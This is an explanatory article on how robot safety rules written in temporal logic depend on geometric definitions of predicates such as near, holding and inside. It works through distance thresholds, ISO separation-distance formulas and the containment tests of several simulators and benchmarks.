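# Defining near, holding and inside: how robot safety rules get their true-or-false predicates from geometry

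## What is a robot predicate, and why does a safety rule depend on it?

A robot predicate is a named condition on objects, such as near(knife, person), that is either true or false at each moment. Engineers use predicates to write safety rules in temporal logic, a family of formal languages for stating what must always be true, what must never happen, and what must come before what. However, a robot's sensors and simulators produce measurements such as positions, distances, contact forces and gripper widths. Someone has to decide which of those numbers count as "near" or "holding", and that decision changes which behaviour the rule forbids.

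Two rules serve as examples from here on. Rule A is "never hold a knife near a person":

> always not (holding(knife) and near(knife, person))

Rule B is "do not let go of the object until it is inside the bin":

> not released(object) weak-until inside(object, bin)

Rule B applies once the robot has picked up the object. From then on, released(object) means "not holding(object)", so both rules depend on the same predicate, holding. "Weak until" is a version of "until" that does not require the robot to ever let go.

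### From measurements to labels

The physical state of a scene is everything about the robot and its surroundings at one moment that affects what happens next, including joint angles, the positions and orientations of objects, contacts, and some quantities that no sensor observes directly. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026), a dissertation on robots whose behaviour people can check, treats a predicate with its objects filled in as a function that takes this state and returns true or false. Logicians call this an atomic proposition because it does not break down into simpler statements.

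The labelling function L takes a physical state and returns the set of predicates that are true in it. In symbols, L: X → 2^AP, where X is the set of physical states, AP is the set of atomic propositions, and 2^AP is the set of all subsets of AP. If AP contains only holding(knife) and near(knife, person), L has four possible outputs: neither predicate, only the first, only the second, or both.

The same function also works in the other direction. For a predicate p, collect every physical state in which p counts as true:

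> T(p) = { x in X : p is in L(x) }

The truth set of a predicate p, written T(p), is the set of physical states in which p is true, and its edge is the boundary. Suppose an engineer decides that a knife is near a person when the gap between their surfaces is at most 0.5 metres, an illustrative figure. The truth set of near(knife, person) then contains every arrangement of arm, knife and person with a gap of up to 0.5 metres, and the boundary consists of the arrangements where the gap is exactly 0.5 metres. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026) point out in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* that a labelling function therefore divides the space of physical states into cells, with one label set per cell. The predicates holding and near give four cells, and Rule A forbids the one where T(holding) and T(near) overlap. The robot must stay out of that region, and the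 choice of 0.5 metres sets part of the region's boundary.

Robotics took predicates from symbolic planning. The STRIPS planner, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published in 1971, described each action by the facts it needs, adds and deletes. Temporal logic came later. In *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning*, Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas (2009) trace the use of temporal logic for robot controllers back to a walking robot in 1995. Their method turned a formula directly into a controller for a mobile robot. Their predicates were simple. They divided the floor into convex polygons, and the proposition r5 was true when the robot's position lay in polygon 5. The robot detected its surroundings through on-or-off sensors, which they assumed to be perfect.

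Anyone can check the edges of a polygon on a floor plan, but manipulation (robots grasping and moving things) involves many words, such as "near" and "holding", that have no such edges. The benchmarks *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) and *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless carry the practice over to manipulation, computing predicates from simulator data at every step and basing their safety verdicts on the result.

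On a physical robot, L has to work from an estimate of the state. Planners commonly treat any predicate missing from the label set as false. Quartey warns that this convention is useful for search but unsuited to incomplete perception, because failing to detect a book is not evidence that there is no book. Under Rule A, someone could get hurt, because if the camera misses a person, near(knife, person) is absent from the label set and the rule counts as satisfied.

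### Rules about sequences of labels

As the scene changes, L produces a sequence of label sets. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for verifying computer programs, is a language for specifying which of these sequences are acceptable. Standard LTL describes infinite sequences. A variant called LTLf describes finite ones, so it suits recordings of robot behaviour, which are finite.

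Here is a five-step sequence for Rule A.

| Step | What happens | Label set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The arm reaches for the knife | empty |
| 2 | The gripper lifts it | holding |
| 3 | The arm carries it across the table | holding |
| 4 | A person steps up to the table | holding, near |
| 5 | The robot puts the knife down | near |

In this example, "next holding" is true at step 1 because the label set at step 2 contains holding. "Eventually near" is also true at step 1 because near appears at step 4. "Always P" requires P at every step, so it is false if P fails at even one. Rule A requires that holding and near never occur together. They do at step 4, so the sequence violates the rule, and putting the knife down at step 5 does not undo the violation. The arm need not have moved at step 4, because the person closed the gap.

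"P until Q" requires Q to become true at some step and P to be true at every step before it. From that step on, P can be true or false. Rule B applies this pattern to the jar in the next table.

| Step | What happens | Label set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The arm carries a jar | empty |
| 2 | The arm stops above the bin | empty |
| 3 | The arm lowers the jar into the bin | inside |
| 4 | The gripper opens | inside, released |
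| 5 | The arm withdraws | inside, released |

This sequence satisfies Rule B. If the gripper had opened at step 2, the label set there would have included "released" but not "inside", and the robot would have violated the rule even if the jar then fell into the bin. However, Rule B imposes no requirements after step 3, so a robot that then lifted the jar back out and dropped it on the floor would still pass, which the person who wrote the English sentence probably didn't intend.

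Suppose the robot clutches the jar through all five steps, so that every label set is empty. This sequence violates ordinary until, also called strong until, because the predicate inside never becomes true, but it satisfies weak until. "P weak-until Q" means "P until Q, or always P". Peng and colleagues use weak until because, they argue, strong until would count an idle robot as unsafe, whereas the release rule of Huang and colleagues uses strong until. Weak until seems the better fit for a rule meant to prevent dropping, since whether the robot ever finishes the job is a question of task success.

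These operators are defined over steps, not seconds. The meaning of a "step" depends on how an engineer turns continuous motion into a sequence, and Tumova and colleagues describe more than one common way to do it. An engineer can start a new step whenever the label set changes, so that "next" means "after the next change", or read the labels at a fixed time interval, so that "next" means "at the next reading". With a fixed interval, the sequence omits anything that begins and ends between two readings. If a jar leaves the gripper just above the rim and lands before the next reading, it gets the labels "inside" and "released" in the same step, and the drop satisfies Rule B.

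### Automata, monitors and shields

Software can translate each of these rules into an automaton: a small machine with finitely many internal states that takes in one label set per step and moves to a new internal state accordingly. If q is the current internal state and x the current physical state, the update is

> next q = δ(q, L(x))

where δ is a fixed lookup table.

Rule A needs two internal states, "fine" and "violated". The automaton starts in "fine", moves to "violated" when a label set contains both holding and near, and never leaves. Rule B needs three states, "waiting", "done" and "violated". From "waiting", the automaton moves to "done" if a label set contains inside, moves to "violated" if it contains released but not inside, and otherwise stays in "waiting". It never leaves "done" or "violated". Weak and strong until differ only in whether a recording that ends in "waiting"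 counts as a pass.

A monitor is an automaton of this kind that runs alongside the robot, reports violations and takes no other action. It can report a violation as soon as it happens because Rules A and B are what logicians call safety properties, meaning that any sequence that breaks the rule has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy it. Strong until lacks this property on infinite sequences, because a robot that has not yet put the jar in the bin might still do so later.

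A shield intervenes to keep a robot from breaking a rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea for robots and other agents that learn by trial and error. The method combines the rule's automaton with a coarse model of how the surroundings can behave, and treats the combination as a game. The environment picks the next label, the robot picks an action, and the robot loses if the automaton reaches a violation. An algorithm computes the positions from which the robot can avoid losing, whatever the environment does. The shield then permits only actions that keep the game in these positions. It can give the learner a list of permitted actions beforehand, or let the learner choose and replace any unsafe choice.

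The worked example is a water tank that must not reach 100 litres. Up to two litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and once switched, the valve must keep its setting for three seconds. The shield keeps the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add six litres and bring the tank to its limit. A monitor on the same tank would not raise an alarm until the water had reached the limit.

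Applying the same construction to Rule A shows another reason the choice of predicates matters. If the only labels are holding and near, the model cannot distinguish a person 0.6 metres away from a person across the room. In the worst case near becomes true at the next step, so a strict shield could never let the robot pick up a knife. The tank shield avoids this problem because its model tracks the water level in much finer steps than the rule's two limits. A usable knife shield would likewise need more predicates, such as one for a wider band around the person, and an assumption about how fast people move.

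Terms vary across the field. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses "runtime monitors" for components that check a laboratory robot's proposed action against the live state, then pass, modify or block it. In this report, modifying and blocking actions are functions of a shield, although LabGuard's components check individual conditions and do not solve a game in advance.

### Same label, same verdict

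An automaton receives only label sets. With the 0.5 metre definition, a blade one centimetre from someone's wrist and a blade 49 centimetres away produce the same label, and therefore the same next internal state and the same verdict. Gaps of 51 centimetres and five metres also produce the same label as each other, but the verdict flips between 49 and 51 centimetres. If the gap hovers in that range, the label can flicker, which is a separate problem. Speed, blade direction and firmness of grip affect Rule A only if someone has written them into a predicate.

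Reducing measurements to true-or-false labels discards a lot of detail, but it makes rules easier to check by computer. With finitely many labels, a rule becomes a finite-state machine, and a computer can answer questions about it with a graph search that is sure to finish. Signal temporal logic (STL) keeps the numbers and uses inequalities on measured signals as its predicates. Tumova and colleagues note that verification and synthesis problems are generally decidable for linear temporal logic (LTL) but undecidable in general for STL, meaning that no algorithm settles every STL case. STL also needs thresholds, so someone still has to choose the 0.5.

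This limits what a proof about a safety rule can establish. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the automaton accepts the sequence of labels and actions whatever the learner does, provided the model of the surroundings is right. With each label replaced by its definition, the theorem for a knife shield would be that the physical state never enters the overlap of two truth sets. If an engineer has defined those sets badly, the person may still get cut even though the theorem is true.

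*LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, November 2026) gives an unusually clear example of the separation. It presents a monitor for people and robots sharing a workspace, written in Lean 4, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs. The monitor compares distance, speed and contact force with configured limits, classifies each moment as safe, warning, danger or emergency, and then selects an action, from carrying on to an emergency stop. It has no temporal operators and judges each moment separately, but it depends on its thresholds in the same way that Rules A and B depend on theirs. Lean has verified that the robot carries on unrestricted only when the assessed risk is "safe", and that the monitor always picks the mildest action the policy permits.

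These theorems hold for every safety configuration, including one with a warning distance of two millimetres and a stopping distance of one. Under that configuration, a robot could close in on a hand at the full permitted speed while the monitor behaved exactly as proved. Rashid states explicitly that whoever installs the system is responsible for validating the thresholds, and that acquiring the sensor data lies outside the formalisation. The proof is still useful because it rules out an entire class of programming mistakes and leaves a short list of numbers to debate.

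Mistakes can also arise in how a predicate is defined, before any numbers are involved. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) cautions that a formally valid plan can miss what the user meant by safety when the conditions that trigger a rule do not match the situation. Rule A contains such a condition, holding(knife). If it is true only while both fingers of the gripper press on the handle, the automaton will treat the knife as not held when a robot balances it on its open palm and swings it towards someone.

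## How is "near" measured, and how far is near?

Software decides whether near(knife, person) is true by computing a single distance between the two bodies and comparing it with a threshold. Engineers can measure between the centres of the bodies, between boxes drawn around them, or between their surfaces. They also choose the threshold, which in robotics projects has ranged from 5 centimetres to 2 metres for words such as "near", "close to" and "within reach".

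### Centres, boxes and surfaces

Seen from above, a round mug of radius 4 cm sits on a desk beside a laptop that measures 30 by 20 cm, and their centres are 25 cm apart. If the mug lies in the direction of the laptop's long side, 15 of those 25 cm are inside the laptop and 4 are inside the mug, which leaves a surface gap of 6 cm. In the direction of the short side, only 10 cm are inside the laptop, so the gap is 11 cm. In the direction of a corner, the gap is about 3 cm.

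A "within 10 cm" test on the distance between surfaces is true for the gaps of 3 and 6 cm and false for the gap of 11 cm. The same test on the distance between centres is false in every direction, even when the mug touches the laptop, because the centres are still 14 cm apart when it touches the middle of a long edge and 19 cm apart at the middle of a short edge. Raising the threshold does not repair the test. The centres can be 22 cm apart when the mug touches a corner, so the threshold would have to be at least 22 cm, which would also count a mug 8 cm from a long edge as near.

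The error is larger for a person. The centre of a standing adult is somewhere in the torso, and the fingertips of an outstretched arm can be more than 0.7 metres from it. A test of whether the two centres are within 0.5 metres of each other could therefore be false while the blade is touching the person's fingers.

A bounding box is the smallest box that encloses an object. If the boxes' sides stay parallel to the axes of the room, software can compare two of them with a few subtractions, which is fast but less accurate than measuring the surface gap. If the laptop is turned 45 degrees, its box grows to about 35 by 35 cm, with large empty corners 25 cm from the laptop's centre. A mug centred on a corner that faces one of the long edges still has a surface gap of 11 cm, but the two boxes overlap, so the box distance is zero. Because each box encloses its object, the box distance can never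 exceed the surface gap, so for Rule A this error causes false alarms but no missed ones.

The surface gap avoids both problems, and computers can work it out quickly enough for real-time use. SpaTiaL, a specification language that combines spatial relations between objects with temporal logic, builds its distance predicates on a signed distance. This number is positive when two objects are apart, zero when they touch and negative when they overlap, in which case its size is the shortest shift that would separate them. The basic predicate is

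> closeTo(a, b) is true when signed distance(a, b) ≤ ε

where ε is a threshold that the user picks. Touching objects count as close for any ε of zero or more, as anyone would expect. Subtracting the signed distance from ε also gives a robustness value, which tells the user how far the predicate is from flipping. SpaTiaL has a "closer to" relation as well, which compares two distances with each other and needs no threshold.

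SpaTiaL finds the gap with the Gilbert-Johnson-Keerthi algorithm, a standard tool for collision checking. Subtracting every point of one shape from every point of the other produces a new shape, whose distance from the origin equals the gap. The algorithm needs convex shapes, which have no dents or hollows, so the user has to either break a cup into convex pieces, such as cylinders for the body and small blocks for the handle, or accept a shape that fills in the hollow.

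Huang and colleagues also measure the gap between surfaces in SafeManip, where a released object counts as settled only if the gripper is more than 1 cm away from it. They compute the gap from the simulator's detailed collision shapes, but fall back on the distance between boxes or, as a last resort, the distance from a single point on the robot's hand. A 1 cm threshold means something different when measured from a point than from a surface, so a definition should include its fallbacks.

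### Which points of a person count?

Software can calculate where a robot's surfaces are from its joint angles and a model of its parts. It has no model of a person who approaches, so it has to estimate their shape from sensor data. Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019), in *Safe physical HRI*, used a depth camera and OpenPose, a program that finds body points such as the nose, shoulders, elbows and wrists in an image. Distances between points are quick to compute, but they overstate the gap between the person and the robot because a body extends beyond its points.

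To correct for this, the researchers put a sphere around each point. They assigned every part of the body to its nearest point, then made each sphere large enough to reach the farthest part assigned to it. The sphere at the wrist, for example, has to reach the fingertips. Subtracting the two radii from the distance between a human point and a robot point gives an estimate that is never larger than the true gap, as long as the radii are right. With more points, the spheres can be smaller and the estimate closer to the true gap.

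They left out the legs because they assumed the operator would reach into the workspace with only the upper body. That is reasonable at a workbench, but it would be a mistake for a household robot carrying a knife past someone lying on a sofa.

Body parts can also have different thresholds. Svarny and colleagues used a mock collaborative task in which an operator periodically reached into the robot's workspace to replace an object. They got the best performance when the robot ran at full speed until any body part came within a set distance, then slowed down, and stopped only if the operator's head came too close. They had replaced a single near(robot, person) with one predicate for the whole upper body and another for the head.

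The distance also depends on which part of the robot it is measured from. The system in *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) stops a small UR3 arm when an operator comes within about 800 mm of the robot's base. A UR3 can reach about 500 mm from its base, so with the arm stretched out, the gripper could already be about 300 mm from the operator when the predicate first becomes true. Likewise, under Rule A, software that measures from the gripper can overstate the person's distance from a 20 cm blade by up to 20 cm.

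### Thresholds in use

*iGibson 2.0* (2021) presents a simulator of household tasks that uses predicates to check whether a robot has finished a task and to generate scenes that fit a description. The simulator's documentation, Stanford's *Extended States and Logic States*, defines NextTo(a, b) as true when both objects are in the same horizontal plane and the distance between their closest points is below a threshold proportional to their average size. For illustration, if the threshold were half the average size, two 10 cm mugs would be next to each other when less than 5 cm apart, and two 2 metre sofas when less than 1 metre apart.

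This matches ordinary speech fairly well, but it would be a poor choice for Rule A. A knife held just above someone's hand is not in the same horizontal plane as the hand, so NextTo would be false however small the gap. The size rule is also a problem, because it would give a scalpel a smaller danger zone than a bread knife.

The same simulator has a predicate called InReachOfAgent, which is true when an object is within 2 metres of the agent. *BEHAVIOR-1K* (2024), a later benchmark of 1,000 everyday activities, keeps that figure. *Online Grounding of Symbolic Planning Domains in Unknown Environments* (2021) reports experiments in which a simulated agent has to find an object and get within 1.5 metres of it, which counts as "close". The software decides whether the agent can manipulate an object by comparing their stored positions, with a limit of 1.5 metres in one simulator and 1 metre in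 another.

The distances are much smaller for arranging objects on a table. *Predicting Stable Configurations for Semantic Placement of Novel Objects* (2021) defines two objects as near each other when their surfaces are within 5 cm, and touching when they are within 1 mm. The researchers also tested a simple baseline that used point clouds, which are sets of measured surface points. For this baseline, they raised the touching threshold to 2.5 mm but left near at 5 cm. A millimetre or two of error matters much more with a 1 mm threshold than with a 5 cm one.

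Huang and colleagues also use 5 cm to detect that a robot has begun to pick something up, but they add a motion condition. The gripper must be empty and within 5 cm of an object, and it must have been getting closer to that object for 10 consecutive frames, which is half a second at their recording rate. Without the motion condition, a gripper that was only moving past a cup could count as starting to pick it up. Rule A could use a similar predicate that is true only when the gap between blade and person is small and shrinking, but it would miss a blade that stays still beside someone's neck.

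All of these thresholds serve a task. A planner uses a 2 metre reach to determine whether the agent should walk before it grasps, and a monitor uses a 5 cm gap to identify which cup the gripper is reaching for. The thresholds don't indicate how close a knife can safely come to a person.

### What people mean by "near"

Ordinary speakers don't seem to use a fixed threshold either. In an experiment published in 1996, Logan and Sadler showed people a letter O at the centre of an invisible seven-by-seven grid, with an X in one of the other 48 cells. People rated how well a sentence saying that the X was near the O described the picture, from 1 (bad) to 9 (good). *Spatial Prepositions in Context* (Costello and Kelleher, 2006) reproduces the average ratings. Going outwards on one side of the O, they fall from 8.52 in the adjacent cell to 5.91 and then 4.47. Even the four far corners average nearly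 2, so some people still considered an X there slightly near. The ratings show no clear cutoff between near and not near, so anyone defining a true-or-false predicate has to choose one.

Costello and Kelleher then tested whether a third object matters. They showed 12 people images of coloured shapes, some with two shapes and some with three, and asked how acceptable it was to call one shape near another. Adding a third shape lowered the ratings, even when it was on the far side of the reference object. Their best model was

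> nearness(target, landmark) ≈ − distance(target, landmark) + distance(target, third object)

so a target seems less near to the landmark when something else is close to the target. Across the images with a third object, the average correlation with people's ratings was about 0.99 for this model and about 0.93 for distance to the landmark alone. With 12 participants and simple shapes, the experiment is small, but the effect is easy to recognise from everyday speech. We are less likely to say that a chair is near the window if it stands right beside the door.

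A safety predicate should not work this way. If it did, putting a chopping board beside the knife would make the knife count as less near to the person, and the robot could satisfy Rule A by rearranging the objects on the table.

Nearness also depends on size and scale, so the region near a building is larger than the region near an apple. In *Nearness relations in environmental space*, Worboys (2001) ran an experiment on "near" in the kind of space people move through, and also treated the word as a vague relation. Some researchers who model nearness between places compare a distance with the average distance from one place to all the others in the scene, so the threshold is larger when the places are farther apart.

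According to the linguist Annette Herskovits, as reported by Hund and Plumert (2007), one object is near another if the distance between them is at most some threshold, and that threshold "is an implicit variable whose value is contextually determined". A robot predicate has the same form, except that someone has to set the threshold beforehand.

What counts as near depends partly on the purpose of the description. Costello and Kelleher mention that "near" means something quite different for a bomb than for another object of the same size. We call a bomb near when it could hurt us. For a knife in a moving robot arm, the corresponding question is whether the robot could still stop before the blade reached the person, which can be calculated.

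### Near as a stopping distance

Industrial safety engineers already calculate this number. In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, and it has since absorbed the material into the standard ISO 10218-2:2025. Under one of the operating modes in the specification, called speed and separation monitoring, a robot must stop whenever a person comes closer than the protective separation distance. Svarny and colleagues give the formula:

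> S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_p is the shortest permitted distance between any person in the workspace and any moving hazardous part of the robot system, including a knife in the gripper. It must allow for everything that can reduce the separation from the moment the person crosses that limit until the robot stops.

The table covers two cases, a fast robot and a slow one. In both, the person walks straight towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, the usual assumption when no sensor measures their speed, and the system takes 0.1 seconds to react. The fast robot moves at 1.0 metre per second and needs another 0.3 seconds to stop. The slow one moves at 0.25 metres per second and needs another 0.1 seconds. Both slow down at a constant rate, so the braking distance is half the initial speed times the stopping time.

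| Term | What it covers | Fast robot | Slow robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | The person's travel while the robot reacts and stops | 0.64 m | 0.32 m |
| S_r | The robot's travel before it starts braking | 0.10 m | 0.025 m |
| S_s | The robot's travel while braking | 0.15 m | 0.0125 m |
| C + Z_d + Z_r | How far a body part can intrude before the sensor detects it, plus the position uncertainties of person and robot | 0.16 m | 0.16 m |
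| S_p | Total | 1.05 m | 0.52 m |

The person's walking accounts for about 60 per cent of the distance in both cases. A fast reaction and short stopping time therefore limit how far both the person and the robot travel.

The 0.5 metre threshold used so far for near(knife, person) is almost enough for the slow robot but much too small for the fast one. Suppose the person crosses the 0.5 metre line and every measurement is perfect, so a monitor labels the scene correctly at every step. During the fast robot's reaction time, the gap shrinks by 0.26 metres. The robot then starts to brake, but the blade stabs the person about 0.2 seconds after the crossing, while still moving at about 0.67 metres per second.

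*Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) applies the formula to another example, with a robot speed of 5 metres per second, a reaction time of 4 milliseconds, a stopping time of 100 milliseconds and a stopping distance of 50 mm. The total is 0.236 metres, leaving out the intrusion distance and the uncertainty about the person's position. The arithmetic is right, but the stopping distance seems too short. A robot that brakes evenly from 5 metres per second over 100 milliseconds travels 250 mm, which would raise the total to about 0.44 metres. Underestimating the stopping distance makes the total too small, so engineers need to measure that distance on the actual machine, with its actual load.

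### One threshold, or one for each speed?

An engineer can compute S_p once for the worst case or recompute it continuously. Svarny and colleagues chose a fixed value based on the highest speed they had measured, which gives a simple predicate with one threshold. But with a fixed value, the fast robot in the table would have to treat everyone within 1.05 metres as near even when it was moving slowly, which could make it useless in a small kitchen.

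Factories often soften this with two zones. The robot slows down when a person enters the outer zone and stops when they enter the inner one. Each zone is a predicate with its own threshold, and the outer one is the kind of wider band that a usable knife shield would need.

The continuous version turns the calculation round. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) uses the current separation S to find the highest speed at which the robot may move towards the person. If the robot can brake at a deceleration a and reacts in time T, and the person approaches at speed v_h, then solving the separation formula for the robot's speed gives

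> v_max = √( v_h² + (a·T)² + 2a·(S − C) ) − a·T − v_h

where C now stands for all the sensing allowances together. With the fast robot's numbers (a deceleration of 3.33 metres per second squared, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and an allowance of 0.16 metres), a separation of 1.05 metres permits 1.0 metre per second, as it should. At 0.75 metres the limit is about 0.64 metres per second, at 0.5 metres it is about 0.29, and at 0.32 metres it reaches zero.

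The labelling function can use this result directly by defining near(knife, person) as true when the gap is smaller than the S_p for the robot's present speed. The truth set then contains combinations of distance and speed. A knife 0.75 metres from a person is near if it approaches at 1.0 metre per second, but not if it approaches at 0.5. The robot can make the predicate false by slowing down, without moving away.

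This allows the robot to do more useful work, but it also changes what Rule A means. The separation distance is meant to prevent a moving robot from hitting someone. Once the robot has stopped, the requirement is met, even if the knife is pointing at the person's stomach and the person is still walking. Walking into a stationary padded arm is fairly harmless, but a stationary blade can still cause serious injury, so a rule about knives probably needs a fixed minimum gap as well as one that depends on speed.

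ISO/TS 15066 also has a mode called power and force limiting, which permits contact with a moving robot. It caps the robot's speed so that an impact stays below limits set for each region of the human body. This helps little with Rule A, because a knife can cut with a force that a person would barely notice from a blunt surface.

ISO/TS 15066 and ISO 10218-2 cover robots in industrial settings, where an employer can train staff, mark the floor and keep children out. They don't cover robots in homes. An engineer can use the same calculation for a household robot, but has to reconsider the inputs. For instance, if a child runs at 3 metres per second, the fast robot's separation distance rises from 1.05 to 1.61 metres.

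## How does a robot decide that one thing is inside or on another?

Software decides whether an object is inside a container by checking whether a single point of the object, usually its centre, or its whole shape lies within the container's hollow. For one object to be "on" another, the software generally requires that the two touch and that the supporting object is underneath. Different tests give different results in many ordinary cases, such as a spoon in a mug.

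### Eight exact relations

On paper, "inside" can be exact. The region connection calculus, or RCC-8, has eight possible relations between two regions of space, and exactly one of them holds for any pair. For an apple and a region R, they are:

| Relation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Disconnected | The apple and R share no point |
| Externally connected | They touch but do not overlap |
| Partially overlapping | They overlap, and each has a part outside the other |
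| Equal | They fill exactly the same space |
| Tangential proper part | The apple lies within R and touches its edge |
| Non-tangential proper part | The apple lies within R without touching its edge |
| The two converses | R lies within the apple, with or without touching its edge |

Heintz and de Leng (2014), in *Spatio-Temporal Stream Reasoning with Incomplete Spatial Information*, built RCC-8 into a system that checks temporal-logic rules while a robot is running. In their example, an unmanned aircraft must not fly low over an urban area for more than three minutes. Once the area it occupies overlaps an urban area, the aircraft has three minutes to climb or become disconnected from that urban area.

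RCC-8 lets software combine known relations to infer others without measuring them with a sensor. If an apple is a proper part of a bowl's hollow, and the hollow is disconnected from the sink, the apple must be disconnected from the sink too. When information is incomplete, the system keeps every relation that is still possible and can return "unknown", which is safer than treating whatever the robot has not seen as false.

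However, this system takes relations as its input, so other software first has to derive them from geometry. For "inside", that is the hard part, because an apple lying in a bowl only touches the bowl's material. The two are externally connected, but so are a bowl and an apple leaning against its outside. The software therefore needs another region, the hollow, and someone has to decide where it ends, because nothing physical closes a bowl at the top. If the hollow ends in a flat plane at the rim, an apple that lies in the bowl but sticks up slightly only partially overlaps the hollow, and so does an apple that a gripper holds with just its underside below the rim.

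Two bodies touch when the gap between their surfaces is zero, but a noisy measurement is almost never exactly zero, so implementations add a tolerance. KTH-RPL Planiacs' *Module spatial.geometry*, the code library for the SpaTiaL language, by default counts two objects as touching when they are within 5 units of each other.

Chiatti, Bardaro and colleagues (2022) note in *A Spatial Reasoning Framework for Commonsense Reasoning in Visually Intelligent Agents* that "in" has several senses. People say that a cat is in a box even when its tail hangs out. To capture this sense, the framework defines partial containment by comparing two counts of points. The first is the number of points in the cross-section where the object leaves the container, such as a slice through the cat's tail. The second is the number of points in the container's space immediately around the part of the object that is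 inside. The object is partly in the container if the first count is smaller.

This definition determines which of two objects holds the other, but it doesn't measure how far in the object is. Suppose a flat plate pokes one centimetre into a box-shaped cupboard. The cut is one cross-section of the plate. The surrounding space includes an equal area in front of the plate, plus the areas above, below and beside it, so its count is always larger. The definition therefore classifies the plate as partly in the cupboard at any depth.

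### Four tests for "inside"

*iGibson 2.0* counts an object as inside a container if two perpendicular lines through the object's centre of mass each hit the container's surface in both directions. Requiring two lines rather than three allows open containers to count. In a bowl, two horizontal lines hit the walls on all four sides. In an open cupboard, the front-to-back line passes out through the opening, but the vertical and side-to-side lines both hit the cupboard in both directions.

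This test needs only the container's shape, so nobody has to mark the hollow by hand. It also treats anything the container surrounds as inside it. An eraser lying in the hole of a roll of tape counts as inside the roll, even though it would stay behind if someone picked the roll up.

OmniGibson's *inside*, the source code for the same predicate in the successor to that simulator, uses a different test:

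1. Find the centre of the object's bounding box, with sides parallel to the axes of the room.
2. If the centre is outside the container's own box, return false.
3. Otherwise, return true if the centre lies in a fillable volume, an invisible shape in the container's model that marks where contents go.

Step 2 saves time because comparing a point with a box takes little compute. The result depends on step 3, and therefore on how a person drew the volume. In a code comment, a developer suggests testing points on the object's boundary instead of its centre, but the code still uses the centre. The predicate also raises an error for cloth containers, so it cannot determine whether something is in a fabric bag.

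OmniGibson can also run the predicate in reverse, creating a scene in which one object is inside another, and this process is much stricter than the true-or-false test. It first tries positions where the object's whole bounding box should fit, and falls back on looser ones for objects that are too large. It then simulates the physics and rejects a placement if the object cuts into a wall, touches nothing within half a second, pushes the container too far or swings its door. The true-or-false test has none of these conditions, so it counts an apple as "inside" even when a gripper is holding it in mid-air within the container's volume.

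SpaTiaL tests the whole shape. In its original form, an object is enclosed if no point of it lies outside the container. Luo, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable SpaTiaL*, first shrink the container by a margin δ on every side. If sd(u, b) is the signed distance from a point u to the container's boundary, negative on the inside, then the robustness is

> robustness of enclosed(a, b) = − δ − (largest sd(u, b) over all points u of a)

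With a margin of 1 cm, if the part of the object closest to the boundary is 3 cm inside it, the robustness is −1 + 3 = 2 cm, and the object is enclosed with 2 cm to spare. If a corner instead sticks out by 1 cm, the robustness is −1 − 1 = −2 cm.

Any positive margin δ can make an object resting in a container fail the test. If the container's region ends at the floor of a bin, an apple lying on that floor has a largest signed distance of zero, so its robustness is −δ. An engineer can avoid this by extending the region below the floor.

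SpaTiaL requires convex shapes, which can fill in a container's hollow. This makes nearness measurements less accurate, but the enclosure test depends on it, because an object in the hollow then lies within the container's shape. However, a single convex shape around a mug also fills the gap between the handle and the cup, so a pea lodged in the handle is wrongly counted as inside the mug.

The KTH-RPL Planiacs library uses flat polygons and no margin. It checks whether every corner of one polygon lies within the other, which is enough because both are convex. This suits blocks that a robot pushes around a table. But seen from above, an apple a metre over a bowl has the same outline as an apple in it, so a robot under Rule B could drop things from any height.

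Huang and colleagues define a "strict interior" for fixtures that open, such as cabinets, drawers, fridges and microwaves. They take a box around the fixture, aligned with it, and shrink it by 10 per cent of each dimension, up to a limit of 4 cm, so that something only in the doorway does not count as inside. Without the limit, a fridge 180 cm tall would lose 18 cm at the bottom if the software takes the 10 per cent off each side, and food on the lowest shelf would count as outside.

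Even 4 cm can be too much for flat objects. If the box includes the boards of a tall cabinet, a plate 2 cm thick on a base 2 cm thick has its centre only 3 cm above the bottom of the box, below the strict interior. The plate would not count as inside however far back it was, so it would never trigger a rule that begins when an object enters the cabinet.

The test also seems looser than its description. Huang and colleagues summarise their release rule as "Release only once fully inside". In the implementation, the gripper counts as inside when the centre of its box is in the strict interior, and the object has to pass "the same membership test". A large object can pass that test while part of it is still outside.

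They use a second definition for one fixture, the microwave, which counts as empty only if no food is even partly inside it, ignoring any item the robot is carrying in or out at the time. An apple left halfway through the doorway therefore keeps the microwave from counting as empty, even though the apple is not in the strict interior. Each definition is the cautious one for its own rule, because the robot could do harm by releasing an object before it is fully inside, or by treating the microwave as empty when food is still partly in it.

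### A plate, a fruit bowl and two utensils

The table applies the four tests to the same cases. The plate is 26 cm across, and 14 cm of it is past the doorway of a cupboard 30 cm deep. The apple lies on a pile of fruit in a bowl, with its centre 3 cm above the rim. The two utensils are straight and stand upright in a mug 10 cm deep. The fillable volumes and the regions for the enclosure test end at the doorway or the rim. Huang and colleagues don't apply their strict interior to bowls or mugs, so the last column shows what their recipe would give.

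| Case | Lines through the centre of mass | Box centre in fillable volume | Whole shape enclosed | Strict interior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, just over half inserted | inside | inside | not inside | not inside |
| Apple on top of the pile | not inside | not inside | not inside | not inside |
| 18 cm utensil | inside | inside | not inside | on the boundary |
| 22 cm utensil | not inside | not inside | not inside | not inside |

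The plate's centre is 1 cm past the doorway, so the plate passes the first two tests. The strict interior begins 3 cm in, so the plate would pass that test once its centre had moved another 2 cm, with 10 cm of the plate still sticking out. The enclosure test stays false until the whole plate is in.

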